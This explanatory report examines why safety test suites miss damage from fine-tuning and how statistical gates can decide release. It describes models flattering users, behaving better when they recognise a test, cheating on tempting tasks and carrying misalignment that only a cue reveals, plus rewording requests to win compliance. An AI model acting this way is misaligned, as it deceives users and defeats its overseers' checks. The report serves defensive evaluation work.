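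The wording of a request can matter more than its subject. In the same study, researchers rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles and tried them on 17 model configurations. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the style that worked best against it. With reasoning turned off, the four Qwen3 models complied with 92.6% to 95.3% of requests in the styles that worked best against them. These peak rates are the highest of 20 results for each model, so they show what a determined user might achieve, not what happens in ordinary use. They also leave little room to detect a regression, since a model that already complies with 95% of such requests can hardly get worse.

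A suite can also miss unsafe behavior when a model reasons for so long that it never reaches an answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a recorded final answer to only 63.8% of AILuminate's 1,200 prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, although the model hadn't refused any of those requests. If fine-tuning makes a model's reasoning longer, a suite with a fixed token limit could therefore show an improvement that users would not see.

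A developer can cover some of these gaps by adding prompts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing 440 requests in nine languages, two modes and 21 wordings would take 166,320 answers per checkpoint, and the suite would still test only requests for something harmful.

### Harmful answers to ordinary questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users in the training data had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. After training, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it.

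A fine-tuned model may volunteer something harmful in response to a harmless question, even when a good answer was easy to give. A suite of harmful requests can miss this change because it contains only requests the model should refuse.

Later work confirmed the effect but found it less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known test had only eight questions, which the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 sentence openings that did not invite a harmful ending, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the bad answers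 from that of fine-tuning in general.

GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 points on this test and 23.1 points on a test of deception. Among 12 open models, only two showed a significant effect with both training seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with only one seed.

They also found that most of the coding skill appeared before the misalignment. In five of seven cases, they could stop training at a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. This is encouraging, although the test may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

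Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured several kinds of harm separately instead of using one overall rate. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. Their 3,202 test items covered eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each dataset, they removed the items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code could not raise its score just by writing more insecure code.

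Each change is expressed as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, uses up 20 of the remaining 40 points, which is a shift of 50%. The table gives the average shift over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Change in refusal rate | Shift in dangerous content | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.3 points | 64.3% | 64.1% |
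| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.1 points | 27.5% | 44.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.5 points | 8.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.9 points | 3.2% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 points | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case of a safety loss that an ordinary suite would probably miss. After fine-tuning, it refused slightly more often, and its rate of dangerous content rose by at most 3.2 points, close to the smallest change that 440 prompts can reliably detect. But its rate of deception rose by roughly 13 to 23 points, based on the models' starting rates of 46% to 70%. Those high rates suggest that the graders applied a broad definition of deception, and only one person checked their labels. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

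Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and misalignment, while Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in very large models. The two teams used different training data, but the choice of questions probably also explains part of the disagreement. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions but an average shift of 18% in discrimination.

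### Losses that appear only with a cue

Even the right kind of question can fail to reveal a loss if the harmful behaviour appears only in a certain context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight standard questions 100 times each. Fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data.

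A system prompt then told the model to answer the same questions inside a Python template, which resembled the training tasks. With only 20% insecure code in the training mix, 22.3% of the answers were now misaligned. Asking the original questions more times would not have revealed this, because none of them included the template.

The cue can be less conspicuous than a code template. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

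Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models trained on insecure code by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. A developer who keeps adding good examples until a failing checkpoint passes the suite could therefore hide a problem without removing it. The researchers built their datasets to produce this effect, so their rates don't show how often it happens by accident. A suite is more likely to catch the problem if some of its prompts look like the fine-tuning data.

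### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented miss was the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The case involved neither harmful requests nor deliberately bad data.

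The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of skills and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user trial.

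Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. The trial relied on similar signs of approval, which helps explain why it did not catch the fault.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when it could not measure them exactly. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try certain updates before release.

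OpenAI trained this update with supervised examples and reinforcement learning, on a much larger scale than a typical customer's fine-tuning job. But the tests missed the problem for a reason that also applies to smaller developers. Adding more harmful requests would not have exposed a model that agreed too much with someone asking for personal advice. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but not a fault that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks and lists monitoring and adversarial auditing as additional methods.

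### Long tasks with tools

A typical suite grades one written answer to one prompt. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can also cause harm by deleting a file or ignoring a restriction, even if its final message looks safe.

Small increases in the risk of an unsafe action at each step can also add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action at each step, and the steps are independent, it takes at least one such action in 4.9% of 50-step tasks. If fine-tuning raises the chance to 0.5%, the figure becomes 22.2%. On 440 single-step prompts, the same change would raise the average number of failures from 0.4 to 2.2, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. Real steps are not independent, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely, so the true task-level figures could be much higher or lower.

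Agents may also behave differently in tests with realistic tasks than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

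Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents knew. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. They did not compare agents before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning damages safety. But the results do suggest that if fine-tuning changes what an agent thinks a test is for, its score can change even if its behaviour in real work stays the same.

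### Models that recognise a test

Models often remark in their reasoning that they might be in a test, but these remarks may understate how often they can tell. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

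Test recognition, like a grader's errors, distorts a before-and-after comparison mainly when it differs between the two models. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts it recognises as tests and 10% of the rest. If it recognises a fifth of the test prompts, its measured rate of unsafe answers is 8.4%. If training raises that share to four-fifths, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, although users would still get unsafe answers 10% of the time.

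*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a real example of this distortion from a small experiment. Models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Without the line, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%, an improvement of 23 points. With the line, the rates were 53% and 7%, an improvement of 46 points, which is twice as large. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task and the opening line most likely to have an effect. That line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the supposed purpose of a test matters more than the bare fact of being in one.

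Large amounts of training seem to change how often models recognise that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also reports that removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer, so recognition can affect behaviour. But these comparisons involve different models or extensive training, so they don't establish whether fine-tuning on a few thousand examples changes recognition at all.

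Whether a prompt looks like a test may have little effect on how a model responds to blunt harmful requests, because the model should refuse them either way. It matters more for agent tasks and questions about honesty, where a model might behave better than usual if the prompt looks like a test.

### How often does damage show on standard prompts?

Fixed suites can detect the most common kind of safety loss because it is broad. A model that has become less likely to refuse will usually comply with more harmful requests of many kinds, so almost any reasonable selection of them will reveal the change. Cao and colleagues needed only 288 requests to find weakened refusal in most of their models. The weakened refusal that Wang and colleagues studied appeared on AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. On both suites that Latif and colleagues used, VibeThinker-3B produced more unsafe output than the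 model its developers had started from (15.4% against 10.5% combined).

Even a short test can be informative about emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues asked all 104 of their fine-tuned models the original eight questions. The rate of misaligned answers had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours. With a list of 56 questions, the correlation was 0.90. So the eight questions did well at separating badly damaged models from nearly unharmed ones.

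The eight questions did much less well at showing what had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of those pairs, the two models differed by more than 20 percentage points in their shift on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Differences were largest when the overall rate was low or moderate, which is where it is difficult to decide whether a model should pass the gate. One dataset of misaligned mathematics answers produced a rate of zero on the eight questions and a 31% shift in deception.

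The correlation of 0.84 is also a poor guide to how well a suite of harmful requests would do. The eight questions are open-ended and harmless, and the training data came from a collection chosen because it causes misalignment, so the damage varied more than most developers will see. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the average shift was close to zero. That is reassuring for a developer who knows the training answers are good, but OpenAI's thumbs-up data also looked good, and training on it caused a kind of fault that the company's release tests did not measure.

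## How should scores be turned into a pass or fail decision?

Even when a suite tests the right behaviour, its score has a margin of error, but a gate must either pass or block the checkpoint. What a pass means depends on the rule that turns the score into a decision.

| Rule | The checkpoint passes if | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The grader flags no more than a set number of answers | This run's result was acceptable, whatever the reference model scored |
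| Significance test | The rise from the reference model is not statistically significant | The suite found no clear rise, possibly because it was too small |
| Margin test | The upper bound on the rise is below the margin | A rise as large as the margin is unlikely on prompts like these |
| Sequential test | The evidence of a change has not reached the alarm level when sampling stops | There was no clear evidence of a change up to that point |

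The margin is the largest rise in the flagged rate that the developer has decided in advance to tolerate.

Official guidance explains how to measure but leaves the choice of pass or fail rule open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidelines in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes in nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, choose the number of prompts by power analysis where possible, and run several trials of each prompt. It also tells them to check automatic graders against human judgements and keep full logs.

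However, the Network's document excludes refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. A developer could follow all of its advice and still have no rule for deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model.

### A fixed limit on one run

Suppose a team blocks any checkpoint with more than 22 flagged answers out of 440, which is a limit of 5%. If every answer independently has the same chance of being unsafe, and the grader makes no mistakes, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of each verdict:

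| True flagged rate | Chance that the gate blocks the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 11.9% |
| 5% | 44.4% |
| 6% | 78.0% |
| 7% | 94.5% |
| 8% | 99.1% |

A checkpoint with a true rate of 4% should pass but fails about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 7% should fail but passes 5.5% of the time. A checkpoint with exactly 22 flags passes, even though the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is 7.1%.

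The team could make a pass stronger evidence by lowering the limit. If it allowed only 14 flags, a checkpoint with a true rate of 5% would pass less than 5% of the time, but a checkpoint with a true rate of 4% would fail 77% of the time. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the team would need more prompts to reduce both.

A fixed limit also doesn't compare the checkpoint with the reference model. If fine-tuning raises the flagged rate from 1% to 4%, the checkpoint still passes 88% of the time. The rule is therefore suitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough in absolute terms, but not for finding safety regressions.

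The binomial figures apply when the team draws a new set of similar prompts for every run. Results usually vary less when the team reruns the same prompts, because some prompts nearly always get the same label. Suppose the model always gives an unsafe answer to 12 of the 440 prompts, does so 35% of the time on another 16, and never does so on the rest. It still averages 17.6 flags per run, or 4%, but the gate blocks it on only 0.6% of reruns, compared with 11.9% under the binomial.

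NIST found a similar contrast in real results. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Rerunning the same questions should therefore change the table score less.

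### No significant rise

A significance test compares the new model with the reference model, usually prompt by prompt with McNemar's test. A significant rise in unsafe responses is good evidence that something changed, but a developer is mistaken to treat the lack of a significant rise as evidence of safety.

In the earlier example, fine-tuning turns 4% of answers from safe to unsafe and 1% from unsafe to safe, so the unsafe rate truly rises by 3 points. With 440 prompts, the exact test misses this rise about 23% of the time, and the gate wrongly passes the checkpoint. With 100 prompts, this happens about 90% of the time. Under this rule, a developer can make a bad checkpoint more likely to pass by testing it on fewer prompts, and a noisier grader can have the same effect.

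Kotawala makes the same point about model rankings: a benchmark too small to separate two models reliably does not show that they are equal.

In the Korean experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues, the flagged rate on harmful English prompts did not detectably change after fine-tuning, but the 95% interval for the change reached +3.8 points, so the data are compatible with a rise of 3 points. A gate that fails a model only when the rise is statistically significant would have passed this one on English, but a developer unwilling to accept a 2-point rise would have needed more evidence.

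### A rise smaller than the margin

In a margin test, the developer assumes that the rise is at least as large as the margin and passes the new checkpoint only if the data contradict this. Medical researchers use the same method, called non-inferiority testing, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

In practice, the developer calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise and compares it with the margin:

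**Upper bound ≈ observed rise + 1.645 × σ_D / √n**

As before, n is the number of prompts and σ_D is the standard deviation of the per-prompt difference. If the observed rise is zero, σ_D is the square root of the share of prompts whose label changed.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and 5% of the labels change, half in each direction, so the two scores are identical. With 440 prompts, 11 turn unsafe and 11 turn safe. The upper bound on the rise in the unsafe rate is 1.645 × √0.05 / √440, or 1.75 points, so the checkpoint passes. With 200 prompts, five change in each direction and the upper bound is 2.6 points. The result is undecided because a rise above the margin remains plausible. A significance test would have passed both checkpoints.

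With 440 prompts, the checkpoint only just passes. If one more prompt had turned unsafe, making 12 that turned unsafe and 11 that turned safe, the upper bound would have been 2.02 points, just over the 2-point margin. Even a checkpoint with no real change would pass only about 60% of the time, because chance often produces a small apparent rise. To pass such a checkpoint 80% of the time, the developer would need about 770 prompts. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple that number.

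The developer also has to decide in advance what to do with an undecided result. One option is to test more prompts, with a rule that accounts for the extra look at the data. Another is to block the checkpoint. With a small suite, this can block many safe checkpoints, but it does not expose users to the risk.

A margin test and a significance test can give opposite results on the same data. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the responses to 28 of 1,840 prompts change from safe to unsafe and 10 change from unsafe to safe. The unsafe rate rises by about 1 percentage point. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time, so the checkpoint fails a significance test. But the upper confidence bound on the rise is about 1.5 points, so the checkpoint passes a 2-point margin test. Both results are correct because the model almost certainly got worse, but by an amount the developer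 had decided to accept.

When very few labels change, the formula makes the bound too small. If no labels change, it gives a bound of zero, even though 440 prompts can only rule out rises above about 0.7 points. An exact method avoids this problem. Grader errors also affect the margin. If they halve the measured rise, as in the earlier example, a 2-point margin on the flagged rate allows a rise of up to 4 points in unsafe answers.

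### Sampling until the evidence suffices

Significance and margin tests normally require the number of prompts to be fixed in advance. A developer who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant difference, will get a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 5%. A sequential test accounts for these repeated checks, so the developer can stop early when the difference is large and continue when it is small.

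Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed such a test around an imaginary gambler. The reference model and the new model answer the same prompt, and a grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. If b is the reference model's score and b′ is the new model's, the betting score for that prompt is:

**S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)**

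Here φ is a small neural network that converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The developer trains it on the scores from earlier batches to separate the two models as well as possible. The tolerance, ε, is the largest change the developer will accept. If it is zero, any change counts.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by each betting score S. If the models behave alike and ε is zero, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so S averages 1 and the gambler cannot reliably make money. If the models differ and the network has learned how, S tends to be above 1 and the wealth grows exponentially. The network trains only on earlier prompts, so the gambler always bets before seeing the answers.

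The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the developer accepts. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts and however often the developer checks the wealth. This is Ville's inequality.

As a simplified example, suppose each answer is labelled safe or unsafe, and φ is always +0.2 for a safe answer and −0.2 for an unsafe one. Each answer that changes from safe to unsafe then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, each that changes from unsafe to safe multiplies it by 0.6, and each that keeps its label leaves it unchanged. If 18 answers become unsafe and 4 become safe, the wealth ends at 1.4¹⁸ × 0.6⁴, or about 55, so the test has raised an alarm. If 11 answers change in each direction, the wealth ends at about 0.15.

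The tolerance divides the wealth by a fixed factor on every prompt, including those whose labels don't change. With bets of this size, a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to a rise of 2.5 points. Over 440 prompts, it divides the final wealth by exp(4.4), or about 81, reducing it from 55 to 0.7. That is no evidence that the rise exceeds 2.5 points, although the measured rise was 3.2.

### How well the sequential test worked

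Richter and colleagues first tested whether their method could detect deliberate damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. The models completed sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and an automatic grader scored the completions for toxicity. With ε at zero, α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts, often only a few hundred, to detect changes in more heavily damaged checkpoints.

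The researchers measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different sampling seeds. They ran the test 24 times per model on up to 4,000 prompts, checking the result after every 25 prompts. It raised one false alarm for Llama (4.2%) and none for Gemma or Mistral. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after each batch, raised two for Llama, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. Even no false alarms in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, so the assurance of a low false alarm rate comes mainly from the mathematics behind the test.

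The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic on average. At low tolerances, the test detected the change in every version in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. It detected the change less often as the tolerance approached the change's estimated size, as it should.

The tolerance ε is difficult to choose because it is not in percentage points. It limits the largest average gap the network could find between the two sets of scores. When the researchers estimated this gap for two damaged checkpoints, the estimate was still rising with added data when they ran out of prompts. They instead suggest setting ε from a change the developer already considers acceptable, such as a different temperature or prompt format.

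That choice can determine the test's result, as it did in their translation experiments. They set the tolerance, ε, to the change caused by adding worked examples to Llama's prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this change was small, and the test distinguished Llama from Aya, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the worked examples changed the results much more, so ε was about eight times as large. The test then found no difference from a larger Aya model in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher.

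The Aya result also shows that the test can raise an alarm for an improvement, so a developer who used it as a safety gate would have to check whether each change was an improvement before blocking anything. The test can't confirm that a model is unchanged. Like a non-significant result, a run without an alarm doesn't rule out a change.

A sequential test can also support a real pass. Kotawala describes replacing the usual interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks the results. The developer can pass the checkpoint as soon as the interval's upper end falls below the margin, or block it as soon as the lower end rises above the margin. However, in Kotawala's analysis, the threshold for a clear difference was about twice as high as for a test with a fixed number of questions.

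### Why a short list is not a stream

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that each prompt is new and drawn independently from the same source. A suite of 440 prompts can meet this assumption only until all of them have been used. If the evidence is still inconclusive at that point, the developer may be tempted to reuse them, which would violate the assumption.

Suppose fine-tuning has no overall effect on requests of this kind, but by chance 11 of the 440 prompts turn unsafe and 4 turn safe. With the simplified bets above, the wealth after one pass is 5.2, well short of an alarm. With greedy decoding, a second pass gives the same labels and multiplies the wealth by 5.2 again, to 27.5. This raises an alarm, even though the second pass added no new information. The neural network makes this worse, because by the second pass it has already trained on these answers.

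A developer can continue testing by drawing prompts from the list at random, with repeats allowed, and generating a new answer each time. The draws are then independent and the guarantee holds, but only for the average over those 440 prompts. To conclude anything about similar requests outside the list, the developer needs new prompts, from a larger collection or from a program that generates them.

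### Running the suite again after an alarm

After an alarm, many developers will want to run the suite again and block the checkpoint only if it fails both times. With 440 new prompts per run and the 5% limit, this rule would block a checkpoint with a true rate of 4% only 1.4% of the time, instead of 11.9% with a single run. But a checkpoint with a true rate of 7% would pass 10.8% of the time instead of 5.5%. If the developer allowed up to five runs and accepted the first pass, that same checkpoint would get through about 25% of the time.

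Repeating the same prompts removes only the random variation between reruns. If the suite happens to contain 24 prompts that the model always fails, every rerun will give at least 24 flags, even if the model's failure rate on similar prompts is only 4%.

Rerunning the tests also doesn't remove grader bias. If the grader wrongly flags more of the new model's safe answers, a second run will show nearly the same false rise, which the developer might take as confirmation. Richter and colleagues found that random noise in the grader's scores slowed their test but did not stop it from eventually detecting the damage. They also warn that an imperfect grader can cause an alarm by reacting to a change in the answers other than the damage. The developer can find out whether this has happened only by reading the answers or checking them with a more reliable grader.

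Rerunning the suite only after alarms also biases the procedure towards passing, because nobody rechecks the checkpoints that passed by luck. Running the suite the same number of times on every checkpoint and averaging the results is fairer. If that is impractical, the developer can fix the rerun rule in advance and calculate the error rates of the whole procedure, as above. In either case, the developer should keep the first result in the record.

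### Separate limits for each kind of harm

A serious safety loss in one category may barely change the average. If a model starts giving unsafe responses to three of the ten prompts about one kind of harm, the flagged rate in that category rises by 30 percentage points, but the overall rate for 440 prompts rises by only 0.7. A separate limit for each category, like those OpenAI uses for its 13 categories, would expose the change.

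Each added limit raises the chance of a false alarm. If the gate tests 13 categories separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%. With SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, it is 90%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Richter and colleagues suggest it for developers who want a separate tolerance for each behaviour, because their own method allows only one tolerance for all behaviours.

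The correction leaves almost no power to detect safety loss in small categories. With 44 categories, each test needs a p-value below 0.11%. If all ten prompts in a category turn unsafe, the two-sided McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.20%, so even the worst possible result is not significant. A one-sided test gives 0.10%, just below the threshold, so it can detect a loss only if all ten prompts turn unsafe.

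A developer can instead group the categories into three or four levels of severity and write more prompts for the most severe level. The International Network advises evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, using averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. For the most dangerous requests, such as those about weapons, a single new unsafe answer could trigger human review before release. This rule needs no significance test because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to review.

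### Setting the margin and the false-alarm rate

The usual 5% false-alarm rate is a convention. The right rate for a developer depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the earlier hypothetical example, a team tested 100 checkpoints, 20 of which had actually become less safe, with 70% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows how the results would change if the team used the same suite with a stricter or looser threshold, assuming normally distributed random error.

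| False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 | 113 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 4 | 10 | 64 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 8 | 12 | 45 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 24 | 25 | 34 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a false-alarm rate of 5% is a good choice. If a miss is ten times as bad, the team should accept a rate of 20% to 30%, although about half of its alarms would then be false. The higher rate makes sense when alarms are easy to check, but less so when every alarm means discarding an expensive training run. The best rate also depends on how often fine-tuning causes a loss of safety.

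Developers should base the margin on the harm that a rise in the rate of unsafe answers would cause. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a rise of 2 percentage points means about 200 more unsafe answers each month. A developer who would accept no more than 50 additional unsafe answers needs a margin of 0.5 points. At that margin, if 5% of labels change, a suite would need about 12,400 prompts to pass an unchanged checkpoint 80% of the time.

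Few developers have that many good prompts, but having fewer doesn't justify a wider margin, because the size of the suite has no bearing on how much harm is acceptable. A developer with 440 prompts could report that the suite can rule out a rise of 2 points but not one of 0.5, and then decide whether other evidence is strong enough to justify the release.

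## What goes wrong when the same suite is used again and again?

A decision rule that works well once can work badly when it is used repeatedly. If a developer independently tests 20 harmless changes to a model, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Comparisons that all use the same run of the reference model are not independent. An unusually low reference score makes every later version look worse, so false alarms come in clusters, although they still average one per 20 harmless changes in the long run.

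### How far to believe an alarm

Alarms are less reliable for a team whose changes rarely do harm. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 checkpoints had become less safe, and 14 of the 18 alarms (78%) were real. Suppose instead that 5% of changes cause a regression, and that the test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 cause a regression, and the test detects 40 of them on average. The other 950 produce an average of 47.5 false alarms, so only 40 of 87.5 alarms, or 46%, are real.

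The table shows what happens if the team uses the same suite with a stricter or looser threshold, assuming normally distributed error.

| False-alarm rate per test | Regressions detected, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of a false alarm in 20 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 95 | 32% | 88% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% | 64% |
| 1% | 28 | 9.5 | 75% | 18% |
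| 0.25% | 19 | 2.4 | 89% | 5% |

The last row applies the Bonferroni correction to 20 tests. Nearly all its alarms are real, but it misses 31 of the 50 regressions.

Retesting after an alarm is a better compromise if the team has spare prompts. With the 5% threshold, a second test on new prompts would confirm 32 of the 40 real alarms and about 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones, so about 93% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The team would need the second test for only about 9% of its changes.

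### Small losses that add up

Suppose each of 20 changes raises the flagged rate by 0.4 points, for a total of 8 points. The developer compares each version only with the one before it, using a 440-prompt suite whose smallest detectable change is 3 points. The standard error of each comparison is then about 1.1 points, and a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a 0.4-point rise about 10% of the time. Over 20 changes, the developer would see about two alarms on average, compared with one if the flagged rate had stayed the same, and could easily dismiss both as false.

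A margin test has the same weakness. If the test allows each version to be up to 2 points worse than the last, 20 versions in a row could pass while the flagged rate rises by almost 40 points.

Comparing every version with a fixed early reference solves most of this problem. The rise passes 3 points at the eighth version. Later versions will probably differ from the reference on more prompts, which makes the comparison noisier. But even if 20% of the labels differed by the twentieth version, the smallest detectable change would be 5.9 points, less than the 8-point rise.

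A fixed reference can also hide a loss. If early changes make the model 5 points safer and a later one makes it 4 points less safe, the latest version still looks better than the reference. Comparing each version with its predecessor as well helps reveal such losses.

A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, combines the evidence from successive tests. After each test, the developer updates a running total:

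**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)**

Here xₜ is the flagged rate of version t minus that of the fixed reference, and S starts at zero. A small allowance, k, is subtracted each time so that random variation does not build up. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Common choices are half a standard deviation of the noise for k and four or five standard deviations for h.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, k could be 0.5 and h could be 4. The table shows the same steady drift without the noise, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

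| Version | Rise from previous version | Rise from reference (xₜ) | Running total (Sₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 (alarm) |

If the noise is independent and normally distributed, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 336 tests. A rule based on single scores would need a threshold of 2.75 points to match that false alarm rate, and this drift would reach that threshold at the seventh version, one version after the chart raises an alarm. The chart has a larger advantage when the rate rises once and stays there. It detects a 1-point rise of this kind after about eight tests on average, compared with about 25 for the single-score rule.

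The chart depends on an accurate reference score, because any error in that score is added to the total at every test. If the developer measures the reference half a point too low, false alarms occur about once in 27 tests instead of once in 336. Averaging several runs of the reference reduces this risk. An alarm doesn't identify which change caused the damage, so the developer needs to keep the earlier checkpoints and retest them.

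### Drift over three rounds of fine-tuning

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how safety changed over successive rounds of training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They trained each model on the tasks one after another, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and tested it on 240 HarmBench requests after each stage.

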